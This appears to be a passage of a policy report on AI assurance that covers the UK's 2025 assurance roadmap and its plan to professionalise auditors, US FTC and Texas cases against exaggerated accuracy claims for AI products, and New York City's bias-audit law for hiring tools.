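Frontier found four standard economic reasons why the market was below its potential: information asymmetries, positive externalities, uncertainty about the AI market and a failure to coordinate. For example, a company that pays for a thorough audit makes people a little more confident in everyone's AI but can't charge its competitors for that benefit, so it will tend to buy too little assurance. The government's September 2025 roadmap grouped the problems more practically, into quality, skills, information access and innovation.

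The government admitted that nobody could easily tell which assurance services were good. Some certificates of competence in AI assurance exist, but no organisation accredited by UKAS issues one. The government also cited a finding by the World Privacy Forum, a US non-profit, that as many as 38% of AI governance tools may use metrics that could cause harm.

DSIT had described this finding more exactly in 2024, writing that 38% of the tools the Forum assessed "either mention, recommend, or incorporate" problematic metrics. A guide that merely mentions a bad metric does less damage than software that calculates it. The Forum also assessed only 18 tools, all from governments and international organisations. One of the metrics was a rule of thumb for discrimination in US employment law, which some tools applied far outside that setting. The finding is a good reason to distrust official toolkits,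 but it is weak evidence about what British assurance firms sell.

Firms, especially small ones, told the government that they struggled to find staff. An assessor may need to understand machine learning, law, AI governance and technical standards. For the roadmap, DSIT worked with the Alan Turing Institute to study what AI auditors need to know. They found that auditors must be able to judge both a system's technical compliance and its wider effects on society. They also found that governance audits require more leadership and strategy, while technical audits require deeper knowledge of complex systems. There is no clear route into the job, and firms train most of their auditors themselves because outside courses are expensive and have little practical use.

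Access to information is probably the hardest of the four to fix by voluntary means. Unlike a notified body, a British assurance firm can use only what its client agrees to share. Depending on the job, an assessor may need the training data, the system's outputs, the model's parameters, the records of changes after deployment, or only the management documents. Companies under assessment worry about trade secrets, and some don't keep the records. Others may share more than the assessor needs and create a security risk.

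The government considered three remedies: a technical one, transparency standards, and guidelines on what clients should share. For the technical remedy, the AI Security Institute (the government body that tests advanced models), the AI company Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined have piloted secure enclaves, which are protected computing environments for evaluating AI. The government started with the guidelines, which cost the least and are also the easiest for a reluctant client to ignore.

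The last barrier is innovation. AI systems more capable than today's will need new kinds of test, but assurance firms see little of how developers build such systems, and the government judged that the market had weak incentives to invest in new methods. The government's earlier funding had been small. The Fairness Innovation Challenge of 2024 gave just over £500,000 to four teams working on bias audits in healthcare, recruitment, finance and higher education.

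### Certifying people first

The government considered three ways to raise the quality of assurance, which differ in who or what would receive the certificate.

| Route | Who or what receives the certificate | Expected benefit | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professionalisation | An individual practitioner | Customers can see that a firm's staff have suitable skills | It depends on courses and qualifications that have yet to develop |
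| Process certification | A method, such as a firm's procedure for bias audits | More consistent services, and easier sales abroad | The standards are new, and approval is slow and costly |
| Accreditation | The assurance firm | A mark of competence and impartiality from UKAS | Firms offer very different services, and few standards exist to assess them against |

The government chose professionalisation, mainly because it thought the market was too immature for the other two options. Best practice in AI assurance is still changing, and the government worried that certifying particular methods would risk "inferring consensus where it does not exist". A certified firm might also find it harder to update its methods. The government was also concerned about cost. Under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of IT products, approval takes six months to a year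 on average, and many companies have stayed out because of the expense.

Accreditation of firms was slightly further along, since UKAS was already piloting it for bodies that certify AI management systems against ISO/IEC 42001. But assurance firms do such varied work that the government saw no easy way to write requirements for all of them.

Professionalisation can start before technical questions such as how to measure bias are settled, because a committee can write a code of ethics and a list of skills without answering them. The government had a model in the UK Cyber Security Council, which has drawn up a standard of competence for the cyber security industry and its specialisms. But the government thought a regulated professional body for AI assurance might be premature. It planned to begin with a voluntary code and a skills framework, then move to certification (which usually follows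 a course of study) or registration (where an industry authority assesses a person's existing skills and experience). Auditors would probably come first, because auditing is more mature than the rest of the field.

The weakness of this choice is that even a good auditor needs criteria to audit against, such as the minimum sensitivity that each buyer of the scan-reading software had to set.

The government excluded the certification of AI products from the roadmap and described its plan as a complement to product certification "should a regime emerge". A hospital could therefore learn that its auditor had the right training, but its scanning software would carry no official mark. This doesn't fit well with what 35 members of the public told DSIT's researchers in focus groups in 2024. They mostly didn't want to study assurance in depth, and looked for shortcuts such as a familiar brand, word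 of mouth or a kitemark, the British symbol for a product that meets a standard. They also said they wouldn't trust assurance that came only from a developer with a profit to make.

People in the field disagree about how far professionalisation should go. BCS has recommended requiring AI practitioners to register, ideally with chartered status. The government's version is voluntary and covers only people who do assurance. Someone who breaks a voluntary code can lose their place on a register and still keep working. BCS nonetheless welcomed the roadmap, saying it reflected its members' long-standing recommendations. BCS has an interest in the outcome because it is a membership body that awards professional qualifications.

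The Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the effects of AI on society, makes a more cautious case in *Going pro?* (2025). It treats professionalisation as a way to strengthen the market pressures that already lead some companies to buy assurance. The institute argues that consumers and regulators have more reason to rely on the results if they can see that practitioners follow accepted standards. This argument depends on standards that are still unfinished.

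### Delivery since September 2025

DSIT launched the AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium in June 2026, nine months after the roadmap. BCS leads it, and the other core members are UKAS, the British Standards Institution, the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), the Ada Lovelace Institute, the Chartered Quality Institute and two independent experts. techUK, the technology industry's trade association, runs an advisory group of companies. The consortium will initially run for one year, according to BCS's *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI*.

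BCS's *AI assurance leading a new profession responsibly* sets out what the members have to produce in that year:

- a framework of the skills and knowledge that assurance work requires, including routes in from fields such as cyber security and internal audit
- a voluntary code of ethics, with a process for registering people who sign up to it
- a statement of the information that assessors need for each type of work
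- recommendations on data standards and on fitting the UK's approach to those of the EU and the US
- recommendations on the future of the profession, including the choice between certification and registration

The members have started on the first three. In September 2026, techUK's *One year on* (2026) still listed the lack of an agreed competency framework and of a professional body among the sector's problems. This is unsurprising three months into the work, but it leaves buyers in late 2026 with no better way to choose an assessor than they had before the roadmap.

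In the roadmap, the government promised an AI Assurance Innovation Fund of £11 million, with applications opening in spring 2026. In January 2026 it announced a new Centre for AI Measurement at NPL, the UK's national measurement institute, which NPL called "a cornerstone" of the fund. DSIT's *Centre for AI Measurement* (2026), the official contract notice, shows that NPL received the work without competition, for £10.5 million before VAT over four years from April 2026. These documents don't make clear whether this money comes out of the £11 million. If it does, the centre accounts for about 95% of the fund, and the remainder is roughly the size of the 2024 fairness challenge.

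*UK AI Assurance Innovation Fund* (2026), an entry in the OECD's database of AI policies, listed the fund as active in July. Two months later, techUK was still discussing what the fund should prioritise "as it opens for applications". Assurance firms had probably received little or no money from it by then, unless some had reached them through NPL.

The centre addresses a real gap. According to NPL's *Centre for AI Measurement official launch*, its staff will work on how to define what a test measures, quantify the uncertainty and make results comparable. The scan-reading example raised the same difficulties. If NPL produces agreed methods, assessors could use them whether or not a law requires it. DSIT set undemanding targets in the contract, such as three research outputs a year and three collaborative projects or industry events in total. The centre officially launched in November 2026,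 so it's too early to judge its work.

In July 2026 the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, redistributed the functions of DSIT, the department behind the plan. Responsibility for AI strategy and the AI Security Institute went to the Cabinet Office, while a new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade took on much of the work on science and innovation. Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) does not mention assurance. An official from the new business department was due to give the government's speech at the NPL launch, which suggests that assurance has moved there with the rest of the policy on AI adoption by companies. Kanishka Narayan, who had announced the consortium, remained AI minister. The government hasn't withdrawn the roadmap, but it has separated responsibility for the assurance market from the AI Security Institute, which has the most experience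 of testing advanced models.

*AI Assurance in Critical National Infrastructure* (Buckley, 2026), which techUK published in November 2026, covers AI in sectors such as energy, water and transport. It notes that most organisations in these sectors buy their AI instead of building it, so a good time to ask for evidence is when they are deciding whether to buy. A supplier could reuse the same evidence for several customers, which would save everyone money. techUK also wants continuous monitoring in place of one-off assessments, and a clear owner for AI risk within each organisation. It asked the government to map where operators of essential services use AI and who is responsible for it, which implies that nobody has all of this information at present.

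### Demand without a product law

The main objection to the UK's approach is that a market needs customers and a shared idea of quality, and that product rules supply both. A law that requires a certificate creates buyers and gives every assessor the same requirements to check, while in a voluntary market each client can choose its own. A briefing from the Social Market Foundation, a British think tank, recommended a three-year path to mandatory AI assurance standards, harmonised with the EU and the US.

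The Ada Lovelace Institute supports professionalisation but sees the same difficulty. Computer Weekly's *Ada Lovelace use market forces to professionalise AI assurance* reports that the institute believes rules such as the EU's AI Act and New York City's law on hiring tools had encouraged companies to buy assurance, and that a worldwide turn towards deregulation would probably remove this incentive.

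Some evidence suggests that voluntary demand is growing. techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026) reports that investors now ask for assurance evidence before investing, insurers consider it when deciding on coverage, and buyers are starting to write AI governance into contracts. However, techUK represents companies that sell these services, and it gives no figures for how often this happens. Even in defence and security, where a failure could kill people, techUK's *Growing the UK’s AI assurance market in defence and security* (2026) describes research that found limits on both supply and demand.

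DSIT's study found that most customers bought assurance to reduce risks to their reputation. An audit for that purpose needs to look convincing, and a client with no legal standard to meet has little reason to pay for one that is likely to find faults.

The government replies that companies need assurance under any set of rules. In the 2024 study, DSIT argued that assurance can deal with risks "in the here and now", while the rules are still developing, and that it helps companies show that they comply with existing law. The UK already has laws on data protection, discrimination, product safety and financial services, and regulators to enforce them. According to the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, a group of these regulators, its members can investigate how a company's AI operates and hold the company to account. On this view, demand is low largely because of ignorance. DSIT therefore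 planned an online platform with guidance and a free self-assessment tool, and hoped to build the tool into government procurement, which would create some demand without a new law.

Existing UK law creates some demand for assurance. An employer whose hiring tool discriminates can already lose in court, so it has a reason to get the tool checked. But only 44% of the business leaders in DSIT's survey felt comfortable demonstrating that their AI complied with existing UK rules. DSIT also cited a study by the regulators' forum which found that UK customers increasingly look to foreign laws, including the AI Act and New York's, when seeking assurance. Part of the UK demand therefore comes from other governments' product rules. The EU's postponement of its high-risk rules to December 2027 has probably made assurance less urgent for some of those customers.

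The reply is weaker on shared criteria, because existing laws prohibit certain outcomes but rarely specify how accurate a model must be or how an auditor should test it. In its infrastructure paper, techUK, which does not advocate an AI Act for Britain, asked regulators to publish common expectations for assurance "that the market can build to". Such expectations would answer much of the objection without a certification regime, provided the many regulators involved could agree on them.

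A general law on AI products doesn't look close. In 2024 the government promised binding requirements only for the handful of companies that develop the most powerful models, and it has not yet introduced a dedicated AI law. ICAEW, the accountants' professional body, reported in *Where are we now with AI assurance* that one expert expected regulation could arrive towards the end of 2025. In September 2026 a government spokesperson said that "we should not assume" the existing framework would always be enough, according to Business Quarter's *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation* (2026). A month later Breese (2026) wrote in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that the government could not agree on how far the rules should go or which risks they should cover.

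Burnham has since concentrated on keeping advanced AI under human control. He called on other countries to accept this as a core principle in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026). His government wants an international agreement on safeguards before it introduces a dedicated law at home, and hopes to use the UK's 2027 G20 presidency to secure that agreement, according to *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (Business Quarter, 2026).

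One proposal would go beyond the voluntary model sooner. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the government tabled a new clause for the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would give it broad powers to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their platforms. Officials could then examine a product without the maker's consent, which no British assurance firm can do. The clause would not require the maker of an ordinary hiring tool to have it checked before sale.

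## US enforcement against false claims about AI products

The US, like the UK, has no general law requiring AI products to be certified before sale. But companies that advertise there must have evidence for their factual claims before making them. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency, enforces this rule and has applied it to AI products such as text detectors and face recognition software. State attorneys general, the states' chief legal officers, bring similar cases under state laws against deceptive trade practices.

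### The substantiation rule

Section 5 of the FTC Act bans unfair or deceptive practices in commerce. The FTC (1984) explained in a policy statement why this covers claims made without evidence. A company that makes an objective claim about its product implies that it has a reasonable basis for the claim, and customers would rely on it less if they knew the company had no such basis. So a company that advertises an invented accuracy figure breaks the law even if the figure turns out to be right, although the FTC would often decline to bring a case in that situation.

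The amount of evidence a company needs depends on the product, the harm a false claim could do, the cost of testing and what experts in the field consider reasonable. A company that writes "tests prove" must have the tests. For claims about health or safety, the FTC's *Notice of Penalty Offenses Concerning Substantiation of Product Claims* calls for scientific evidence that qualified people have gathered objectively, using methods their profession accepts.

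The evidence for a claim can come from the seller's own staff. An outside body's approval doesn't automatically protect the seller, because the FTC judges each claim itself. A voluntary certificate would therefore be little help to a company whose advertising went beyond what the assessor had tested.

### Workado's text detector

Workado, an Arizona company formerly called Content at Scale, sold a tool that predicts whether a person or an AI program wrote a piece of text. Until June 2024 it advertised the tool as 98% accurate, or 98.3% in some places, on text from ChatGPT, GPT-4, Claude and Bard. It also said that the tool's training material included blog posts and Wikipedia entries. Its customers were mainly marketers, students and other writers. For about a year, they could pay $49 a month for unlimited use.

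According to the FTC's *Complaint* against Workado, the company had neither built the model nor tested it on the kind of text its customers submitted. Students in Norway had made the model for an undergraduate thesis and put it online. They trained it on abstracts of research papers, half written by people and half by ChatGPT. Workado took its 98.3% from their published results on academic text. On a mix of non-academic human and AI writing, the students' best accuracy was 74.5%, and the model recognised only 53.2% of the AI-written texts. The students had published these figures too, so Workado could have found the problem.

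When the FTC announced the case, it gave 53% as the tool's accuracy on general-purpose text. But 53.2% is the model's sensitivity to AI-written text, not its overall accuracy. If both figures come from the same test, and half the texts in it were human-written, the model's performance on human writing follows from them:

share of human texts recognised = 2 × 74.5% − 53.2% = 95.8%

On these assumptions, the tool would wrongly flag about 4% of human writing. The FTC compared it to a coin toss, which is fair for AI-written text, but a coin would also flag half of human writing. The mistake in the announcement doesn't justify Workado's claim, since 74.5% is also far below 98%. But the mistake does matter to a student worried about a false accusation, because the relevant figure for them is the 4%.

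Workado settled without admitting or denying the allegations. Under the FTC's *Decision and Order* of August 2025, it may not make any claim about how well its AI detectors work unless it has competent and reliable evidence when it makes the claim. It must keep its test data, a record of how it separated that data from training data, and its reasons for thinking the test data suits the expected uses. It must also email its subscribers about the settlement. The order lasts 20 years and includes no fine or refund. Workado can keep selling the same tool, however inaccurate, if it has evidence for its claims about the tool.

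In *Workado, LLC., FTC File No. 232-3092* (2025), the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a US advocacy group, supported the settlement but asked the FTC to make Workado submit its detector for independent testing. The FTC agreed that evidence for a claim can include independent testing, but refused the request because it thought the order already dealt adequately with what Workado had done. The FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2025) had described a requirement that Workado post a statement of the supporting evidence on its website, but the final order does not include it. The FTC can demand to see the test records, but customers still have to rely on what Workado says about them.

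### IntelliVision's face recognition

IntelliVision, a Californian company, sold face recognition software to manufacturers, who built it into products such as home security systems. The FTC's *Complaint* against it, announced in December 2024, covers four main claims from its website and sales presentations:

- The software had one of the highest accuracy rates on the market.
- It worked with "zero gender or racial bias".
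- IntelliVision had trained it on millions of faces.
- A photo or video image could not fool it.

IntelliVision had submitted its algorithms to NIST for testing in 2019, 2022 and 2023. NIST's published results showed that error rates differed by sex and region of birth. In December 2023 the algorithms were not among the 100 best on false non-matches, which occur when software fails to recognise that two images show the same person. The training data contained images of about 100,000 people, and IntelliVision had used software to produce several variants of each image. The company had tested the software's protection against photos and videos, but not well enough to support a claim that nothing could get past it.

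Independent test results were therefore public for much of the time that IntelliVision advertised its software as free of bias. Any manufacturer could have looked them up, but NIST's job was to measure the algorithms, and it didn't compare the results with the claims on the company's website. A third-party test gives buyers little protection if nobody checks the advertising against it.

The charge about bias is harder to judge than the others because people disagree about what the word means. In *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2024), Ferguson, who became the FTC's chairman in January 2025, did not accept that software is unbiased only if its error rates are equal for every group. Others might consider the developers' intentions or how hard they tried to avoid disparities. But he reasoned that because IntelliVision had not defined the word, it needed evidence for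 every meaning a reasonable customer might give it, including equal error rates. On this reasoning, a company that advertised a specific measure of bias would need evidence only for that measure, provided its customers could understand the definition.

The FTC's *Decision and Order* for IntelliVision bans the company from misrepresenting its software's accuracy, its performance across genders, ethnicities and skin tones, or its resistance to being fooled by photos and videos. The company must have competent testing that supports any such claim before making it. It must record the number of images and different people in the test, and any techniques used to modify the images. These records would show if a test set was padded with copies, much as the training set was. The order doesn't require equal error rates, so IntelliVision may sell software that works worse for some groups as long as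 it doesn't claim otherwise.

### Pieces Technologies and the hospital summaries

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells generative AI that summarises patients' condition and treatment for hospital staff. At least four major Texas hospitals were giving it patient data in real time. Pieces advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 per 100,000. A hallucination is a false statement that the AI presents as fact. The Texas Attorney General investigated and announced in September 2024 that the company's metrics were "likely inaccurate" and might have deceived hospitals.

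There is much less public evidence in this case than in the FTC cases. Pieces devised the metrics itself, and the attorney general's announcement gave no measured rate to compare with them, so an outsider can't tell whether the company's stated rate was accurate. Pieces told the HIPAA Journal, a health-privacy publication, that it "vigorously denies any wrongdoing" and believed it had stated the rate accurately.

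The rate is also hard to interpret without knowing what Pieces counted, such as summaries or individual statements. Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* reports that the company had generated more than 5.4 million summaries. One severe error per 100,000 summaries would mean about 54 severe errors. If the rate were per statement, and each summary contained 20 statements, it would mean about 1,080.

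Under the settlement, Pieces agreed to disclose accurately how well its products perform, and to explain what any advertised metric means and how it was calculated. Texas law allows penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, but Pieces paid none, as Privacy World's *Texas Attorney General Settles with Healthcare AI Firm Over False Claims* (2024) notes. The agreement runs for five years, but Pieces can ask the attorney general to end it after one.

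### The FTC's change of course

The FTC did much of its early work on AI advertising under President Biden. In September 2024 it announced Operation AI Comply, a set of cases against five companies. One was Rytr, whose writing assistant could produce customer reviews. The FTC argued that the tool helped people post fake reviews, and its order banned Rytr from offering a review-writing service.

In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the Trump administration told the FTC to review its existing orders and seek to change or drop any that unduly burdened AI innovation. The FTC set aside the Rytr order that December, its first action under the plan, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order*. The FTC found that the facts alleged did not show a violation of Section 5 and that the order did not benefit consumers. Hogan Lovells' *In rare move, FTC sets aside Rytr Order for burdening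 AI innovation* says the decision suggests that the FTC will want evidence of harm to consumers before it calls an AI product unfair.

The reversal probably doesn't threaten cases like Workado's, because Workado had made a claim about its own product, whereas the Rytr case was about what customers might do with a tool. The FTC voted 3-0 to approve the final Workado order a month after the Action Plan came out. Wiggin and Dana's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr LLC Final Order* reports that when the FTC dropped the Rytr order, it also promised to keep pursuing companies that "deceive consumers about the capabilities of their generative AI". Ferguson supported the IntelliVision settlement as a commissioner and chaired the FTC when it finalized the Workado settlement, so the substantiation rule has had support under both administrations.

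In 2025 the FTC finalised a $1 million settlement with accessiBe, which had claimed that its AI tool could make any website meet accessibility guidelines. It also finalised a $193,000 settlement with DoNotPay, which had advertised a "robot lawyer" without testing whether it performed as well as a human lawyer.

### Late, and for few products

The FTC acted long after customers had started to rely on the claims. IntelliVision advertised its software as free of bias from late 2018 to early 2024, and the FTC's complaint came at the end of 2024. Workado had dropped its 98% claim ten months before the FTC announced its case. Under the AI Act, a notified body would at least see a biometric system's test results before the first sale.

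The FTC also looks at few products. In 1984 it switched from industry-wide requests for evidence to non-public requests to individual companies, because the industry-wide requests had cost a lot and achieved little. It rarely announces an investigation before it ends. A buyer can therefore conclude almost nothing from the absence of an FTC case against a product.

The rule also affects companies that the FTC never investigates, because any of them might have to produce its evidence. A careful company will test its product before advertising a number, but a less careful one can avoid the expense of testing by dropping the number and calling its product "trusted" or "powerful" instead. Enforcement therefore removes some false claims but doesn't necessarily give buyers the true figure, and a company can sell a poor product without making any false claims about it.

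### What a report before sale would have needed

An assurance report could have exposed these problems before anyone bought the products, but only if the assessor had started from the exact words of the advertising, because different claims need quite different evidence.

| Claim | What the report would have to contain |
|---|---|
| Workado: 98% accurate on text from four AI programs | Results on marketing copy and other everyday text, for each program, with missed AI text and false alarms reported separately |
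| IntelliVision: one of the highest accuracy rates | Its rank in a named and dated comparison, and the error measure used |
| IntelliVision: zero gender or racial bias | A definition of bias, error rates for each group, and the size of difference the test could have missed |
| IntelliVision: trained on millions of faces | A count of the different people in the training data, checked against the company's records |
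| IntelliVision: a photo or video cannot fool it | The kinds of attack tried, the number of attempts and how many succeeded |
| Pieces: fewer than 1 severe hallucination per 100,000 | Definitions of "severe" and of the unit counted, and a very large sample checked against patient records |

The training claim is the easiest to settle, since doing so requires only access to the data and some counting. For Workado, the important question is whether the test texts resemble the customers' texts. The students had already used large datasets, and more research abstracts would have made the 98.3% figure more precise but no more relevant to marketing copy.

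No test could support "zero bias" if bias means any difference in error rates. Suppose an assessor tests the software on 30,000 pairs of different people in each of two groups, and it wrongly matches three pairs in one group and six in the other. The second rate is twice the first, but with only nine errors, chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about half the time, so the assessor can't say whether the software is biased. A larger test would narrow the range of possible differences but never reduce it to zero, so a report could support only a claim that the difference is below some stated limit. Testing also can't support the claim that no photo or video can fool the software, because somebody may always invent an attack that the assessor didn't try.

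Pieces' claim could be tested in principle, but the test would be expensive. If the rate is per summary, the assessor would have to check about 300,000 summaries and find no severe errors to be 95% confident that the rate is below 1 in 100,000. At five minutes each, this would take 25,000 hours, or more than twelve years of full-time work for one clinician. A single severe error would raise the upper limit to about 1.6 in 100,000, and the claim would fail the test. Software could pick out suspicious summaries for the clinicians to read, but the assessor would then have to measure how many severe errors it missed. A company that can't afford such a test could advertise a less impressive rate, such as fewer than 1 in 1,000, which would take only about 3,000 summaries to support, as with the stadium system's false alerts.

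## New York City's audits of hiring tools

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers to get an independent bias audit before using certain automated hiring tools. The city was the first jurisdiction to require such audits of commercial algorithms. The law creates compulsory demand for audits, which the UK's voluntary market lacks. It places the duty on employers because the city has little power over software companies based elsewhere. Under the EU's AI Act, the makers of these tools will assess their own products.

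### Which tools need an audit

New York City Council's *Local Law 144* (2021) applies to software that uses machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or AI to score, classify or make a recommendation about a person. The law covers this software only if it is used to "substantially assist or replace" human discretion in screening job applicants or employees for promotion. The software doesn't have to make the final decision, so a tool that sorts CVs before interviews can need an audit.

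Much depends on the words "substantially assist". The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces the law, defined them in its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023). A tool meets the definition only if the employer does one of the following:

- relies on the tool's output alone
- gives the output more weight than any other single criterion
- uses the output to overrule conclusions drawn from other factors, including human judgement.

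Suppose two banks buy the same CV-scoring tool. The first gives the score half the weight and splits the rest equally between two other criteria. The second gives all three criteria equal weight. Only the first bank needs an audit, although the same model scores applicants to both. Applicants can't tell which bank is which, because the difference lies in the banks' internal procedures.

The computer must also have at least partly chosen the model's inputs and their weights. According to *Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024), this excludes models whose weights a person set by hand, even if that person meant to discriminate.

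Civil society groups asked DCWP to drop the "substantially assist" test because employers could use it to declare themselves exempt. Industry groups wanted to keep the test, and DCWP kept it. ION Analytics' *NYC AI Audit Law* quotes an adviser who said several clients put their audits aside after seeing the final definition. The clients said people were sufficiently involved in their hiring decisions.

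### Auditors, notices and fines

Under DCWP's rule, an independent auditor is a person or group capable of objective and impartial judgement. The rule disqualifies anyone who has helped to use, develop or distribute the tool. It also disqualifies anyone who, during the audit, has an employment relationship with the employer or the vendor, or a direct or material indirect financial interest in either. It doesn't require auditors to have a licence, a qualification or accreditation. One member of the public objected in a comment that DCWP published with *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)*, arguing that auditors are an industry with their own economic interests and need rules too.

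The audit must be no more than a year old. Before using the tool, the employer must post a summary on the employment section of its website, with the date of the audit, the source of the data, the number of applicants in each group and the results. It must also give the date it began using the tool. The employer does not have to publish the full audit report.

An employer must tell applicants who live in the city, at least ten business days in advance, that it will use such a tool and which qualifications and characteristics the tool will assess. It can give this notice on its website, in the job posting, or by mail or email. The notice must explain how to request another selection process or a reasonable accommodation, if one is available. But the employer doesn't have to offer an alternative unless another law, such as one on disability, requires it, so an applicant who objects to the tool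 may have to look for a different job.

The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and between $500 and $1,500 for later ones. Each day of unlawful use is a separate violation, so fines for a year could reach about $547,500. A failure to give notice is also a separate violation. One auditor told Groves and colleagues that it was unclear whether the fines applied per candidate, which would make them far larger.

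### The impact ratio

The required calculation is short. For a tool that selects people, the auditor works out the share of each group that the tool selects, and compares it with the share for the most-selected group:

impact ratio = selection rate of a group ÷ selection rate of the most-selected group

Suppose 100 men and 90 women apply for a job, and the tool selects 40 of the men and 27 of the women.

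| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 100 | 40 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| Women | 90 | 27 | 0.30 | 0.75 |

This falls below the threshold set by the "four-fifths rule", a guideline in US employment practice under which a ratio below 0.8 generally counts as evidence of adverse impact. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) point out in *Auditing the Audits* that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that enforces many workplace civil rights laws, has called it "merely a rule of thumb".

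The city law sets no pass mark, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.75, or of 0.30, and keep using the tool unchanged. Other laws against discrimination still apply, however, and a rejected applicant who sued could use the published ratio as evidence. Nine of the auditors whom Groves and colleagues interviewed brought up the four-fifths rule as a flawed target that they had to address for their clients.

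The ratio of 0.75 is also uncertain because there are so few applicants. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.50 to 1.11, and if the tool treated men and women alike, chance would still produce a gap at least this wide about 15% of the time. With ten times as many applicants and the same rates, the interval would narrow to between 0.66 and 0.85. That would be good evidence of a real difference between the sexes, but it would not show whether the true ratio was below 0.8. DCWP does not require the summary to include a confidence interval, so readers have to calculate one themselves.

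The auditor must do the calculation for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for the two combined. In a worked example in DCWP's rule, women have a ratio of 0.98 and no racial group has a ratio below 0.84, but Native American women have a ratio of 0.79. The example includes only 17 Native American women, and the tool selects seven of them. Selecting one more would raise their ratio to about 0.90.

For a tool that scores people instead of selecting them, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants. This can hide a large disparity among the highest scorers. If 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, the impact ratio is 1.00. If the employer then interviews only the 20 highest scorers, and 16 of them are men, the ratio for interviews is 0.25, but the published summary would still show 1.00. Gerchick and colleagues criticise the audits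 for relying on measures that don't represent how employers use the tools.

### Disparity and quality

None of these figures measures whether the tool picks good employees. A program that chose applicants at random would have impact ratios close to 1.00 in a large enough sample, and its audit would look excellent. A tool with a ratio of 0.75 could predict job performance well or badly, and its audit would look the same. DCWP's example of a scoring tool rates applicants for "culture fit", and the auditor doesn't have to establish what that means or whether people who have it do better work.

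To check quality, an assessor would need to compare the tool's scores with how people later performed in the job. This is harder than counting selections, because the employer never sees how the rejected applicants would have done. A vendor can therefore claim that its product finds the best candidates, and a full audit under the city's law would provide no evidence for or against it.

The audit's coverage of bias is also narrow. It doesn't cover age, disability or religion, and it doesn't examine the cause of a disparity. In the British recruitment example, the auditor found that the model favoured people from a certain area. A New York audit would detect this only if the preference changed the figures for sex or race.

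The law also does not require employers to measure the bias of the recruiters whom the tool assists or replaces, so an applicant who reads that a tool has an impact ratio of 0.75 cannot compare it with a figure for human recruiters. Another commenter on the draft rule argued that ordinary hiring was far worse, since a recruiter may scan a CV for ten seconds and leave no record of why they rejected it.

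The law allows an auditor to do more than the minimum. Groves and colleagues found that some published reports gave only the required ratios, while others examined the company's data and management in some depth.

### Why a missing audit doesn't prove a breach

In the main field study of compliance, Wright and colleagues' *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students acted as job seekers and searched the websites of 391 employers about five months after enforcement began. They found audit reports from 18 employers (about 5%) and notices to applicants from 13 (about 3%). Many of the employers had headquarters or large operations in New York, according to NYSSCPA's *New York City’s Law for Disclosure of AI in Hiring Falls Short* (2024).

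These numbers look like mass disobedience, but they don't establish it. Wright and colleagues list several reasons why the students might have found nothing. The employer may:

- not use an automated tool
- use one but have decided that the law doesn't apply to it
- not know about the law
- still be looking for an auditor
- have an audit but prefer not to publish it
- have put the documents somewhere hard to find, or have sent the notice by post or email.

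Some employers that post no audit are breaking the law and others are not, but an outsider can't tell which from their websites. The researchers call this "null compliance". Eighteen employers published an audit, but the compliance rate also depends on how many used a tool covered by the law, which nobody knows. The rate would be 90% if 20 employers used one and 5% if 360 did.

Later searches found more audits but didn't solve this problem. Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours looking for every audit published between July 2023 and early November 2024, and found 116 in 44 reports. About 2% of Fortune 500 companies had a published audit, while an industry report found that more than 98% used software to track applicants. Such software often includes AI. Much of it probably falls outside the city's definition, but that seems unlikely to explain the whole gap.

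DCWP keeps no public collection of audits. Employers and auditors sometimes posted a new audit at the same web address as the old one, which erased the earlier results. In those cases, no one can tell whether a tool has become fairer without a saved copy of the earlier audit.

The published results may also be better than those of hiring tools in general. The 18 employers in the field study had posted 13 different reports, and 96% of the impact ratios in them were above 0.8. Most hiring tools may do this well, but an employer with a poor result also has good reasons to keep it private, because the city's fines are small compared with the possible cost of a discrimination case. It can also change its procedures so that the tool no longer "substantially assists" the decision. Wright and colleagues think employers' discretion may explain the high ratios.

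Missing data also makes the audit results less certain. Auditors leave out applicants whose sex or race is unknown and have to report only how many there were. DCWP's worked example has 250 of them, and about 2,570 applicants whose sex and race are known. Even if all 250 were women whom the tool rejected, the ratio for women would fall only from 0.98 to 0.81, which still meets the four-fifths rule. But when Gerchick and colleagues allowed for the missing people in real audits, they showed that the tools could often violate the rule.

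### What the auditors found difficult

Groves and colleagues interviewed 17 auditors and other experts between July 2023 and January 2024. They had invited 42, and some of the auditors with published reports declined, so the sample may not be typical. Most liked the law's aim but didn't think the law worked well. One compared it to the first pancake, which always comes out badly but has to be made before the others.

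Auditors often had trouble getting data. The employer has the legal duty, but the vendor often has the data and may refuse to share it or cite a non-disclosure agreement. One auditor described having to be "kind of aggressive" with a vendor. Some clients had never recorded applicants' sex or ethnicity, and wrongly concluded from this that their tools couldn't be biased. Auditors also reported that people in the field guess applicants' race or sex from their names, although the city prohibits this. One client with no data on gender assumed an even split between men and women.

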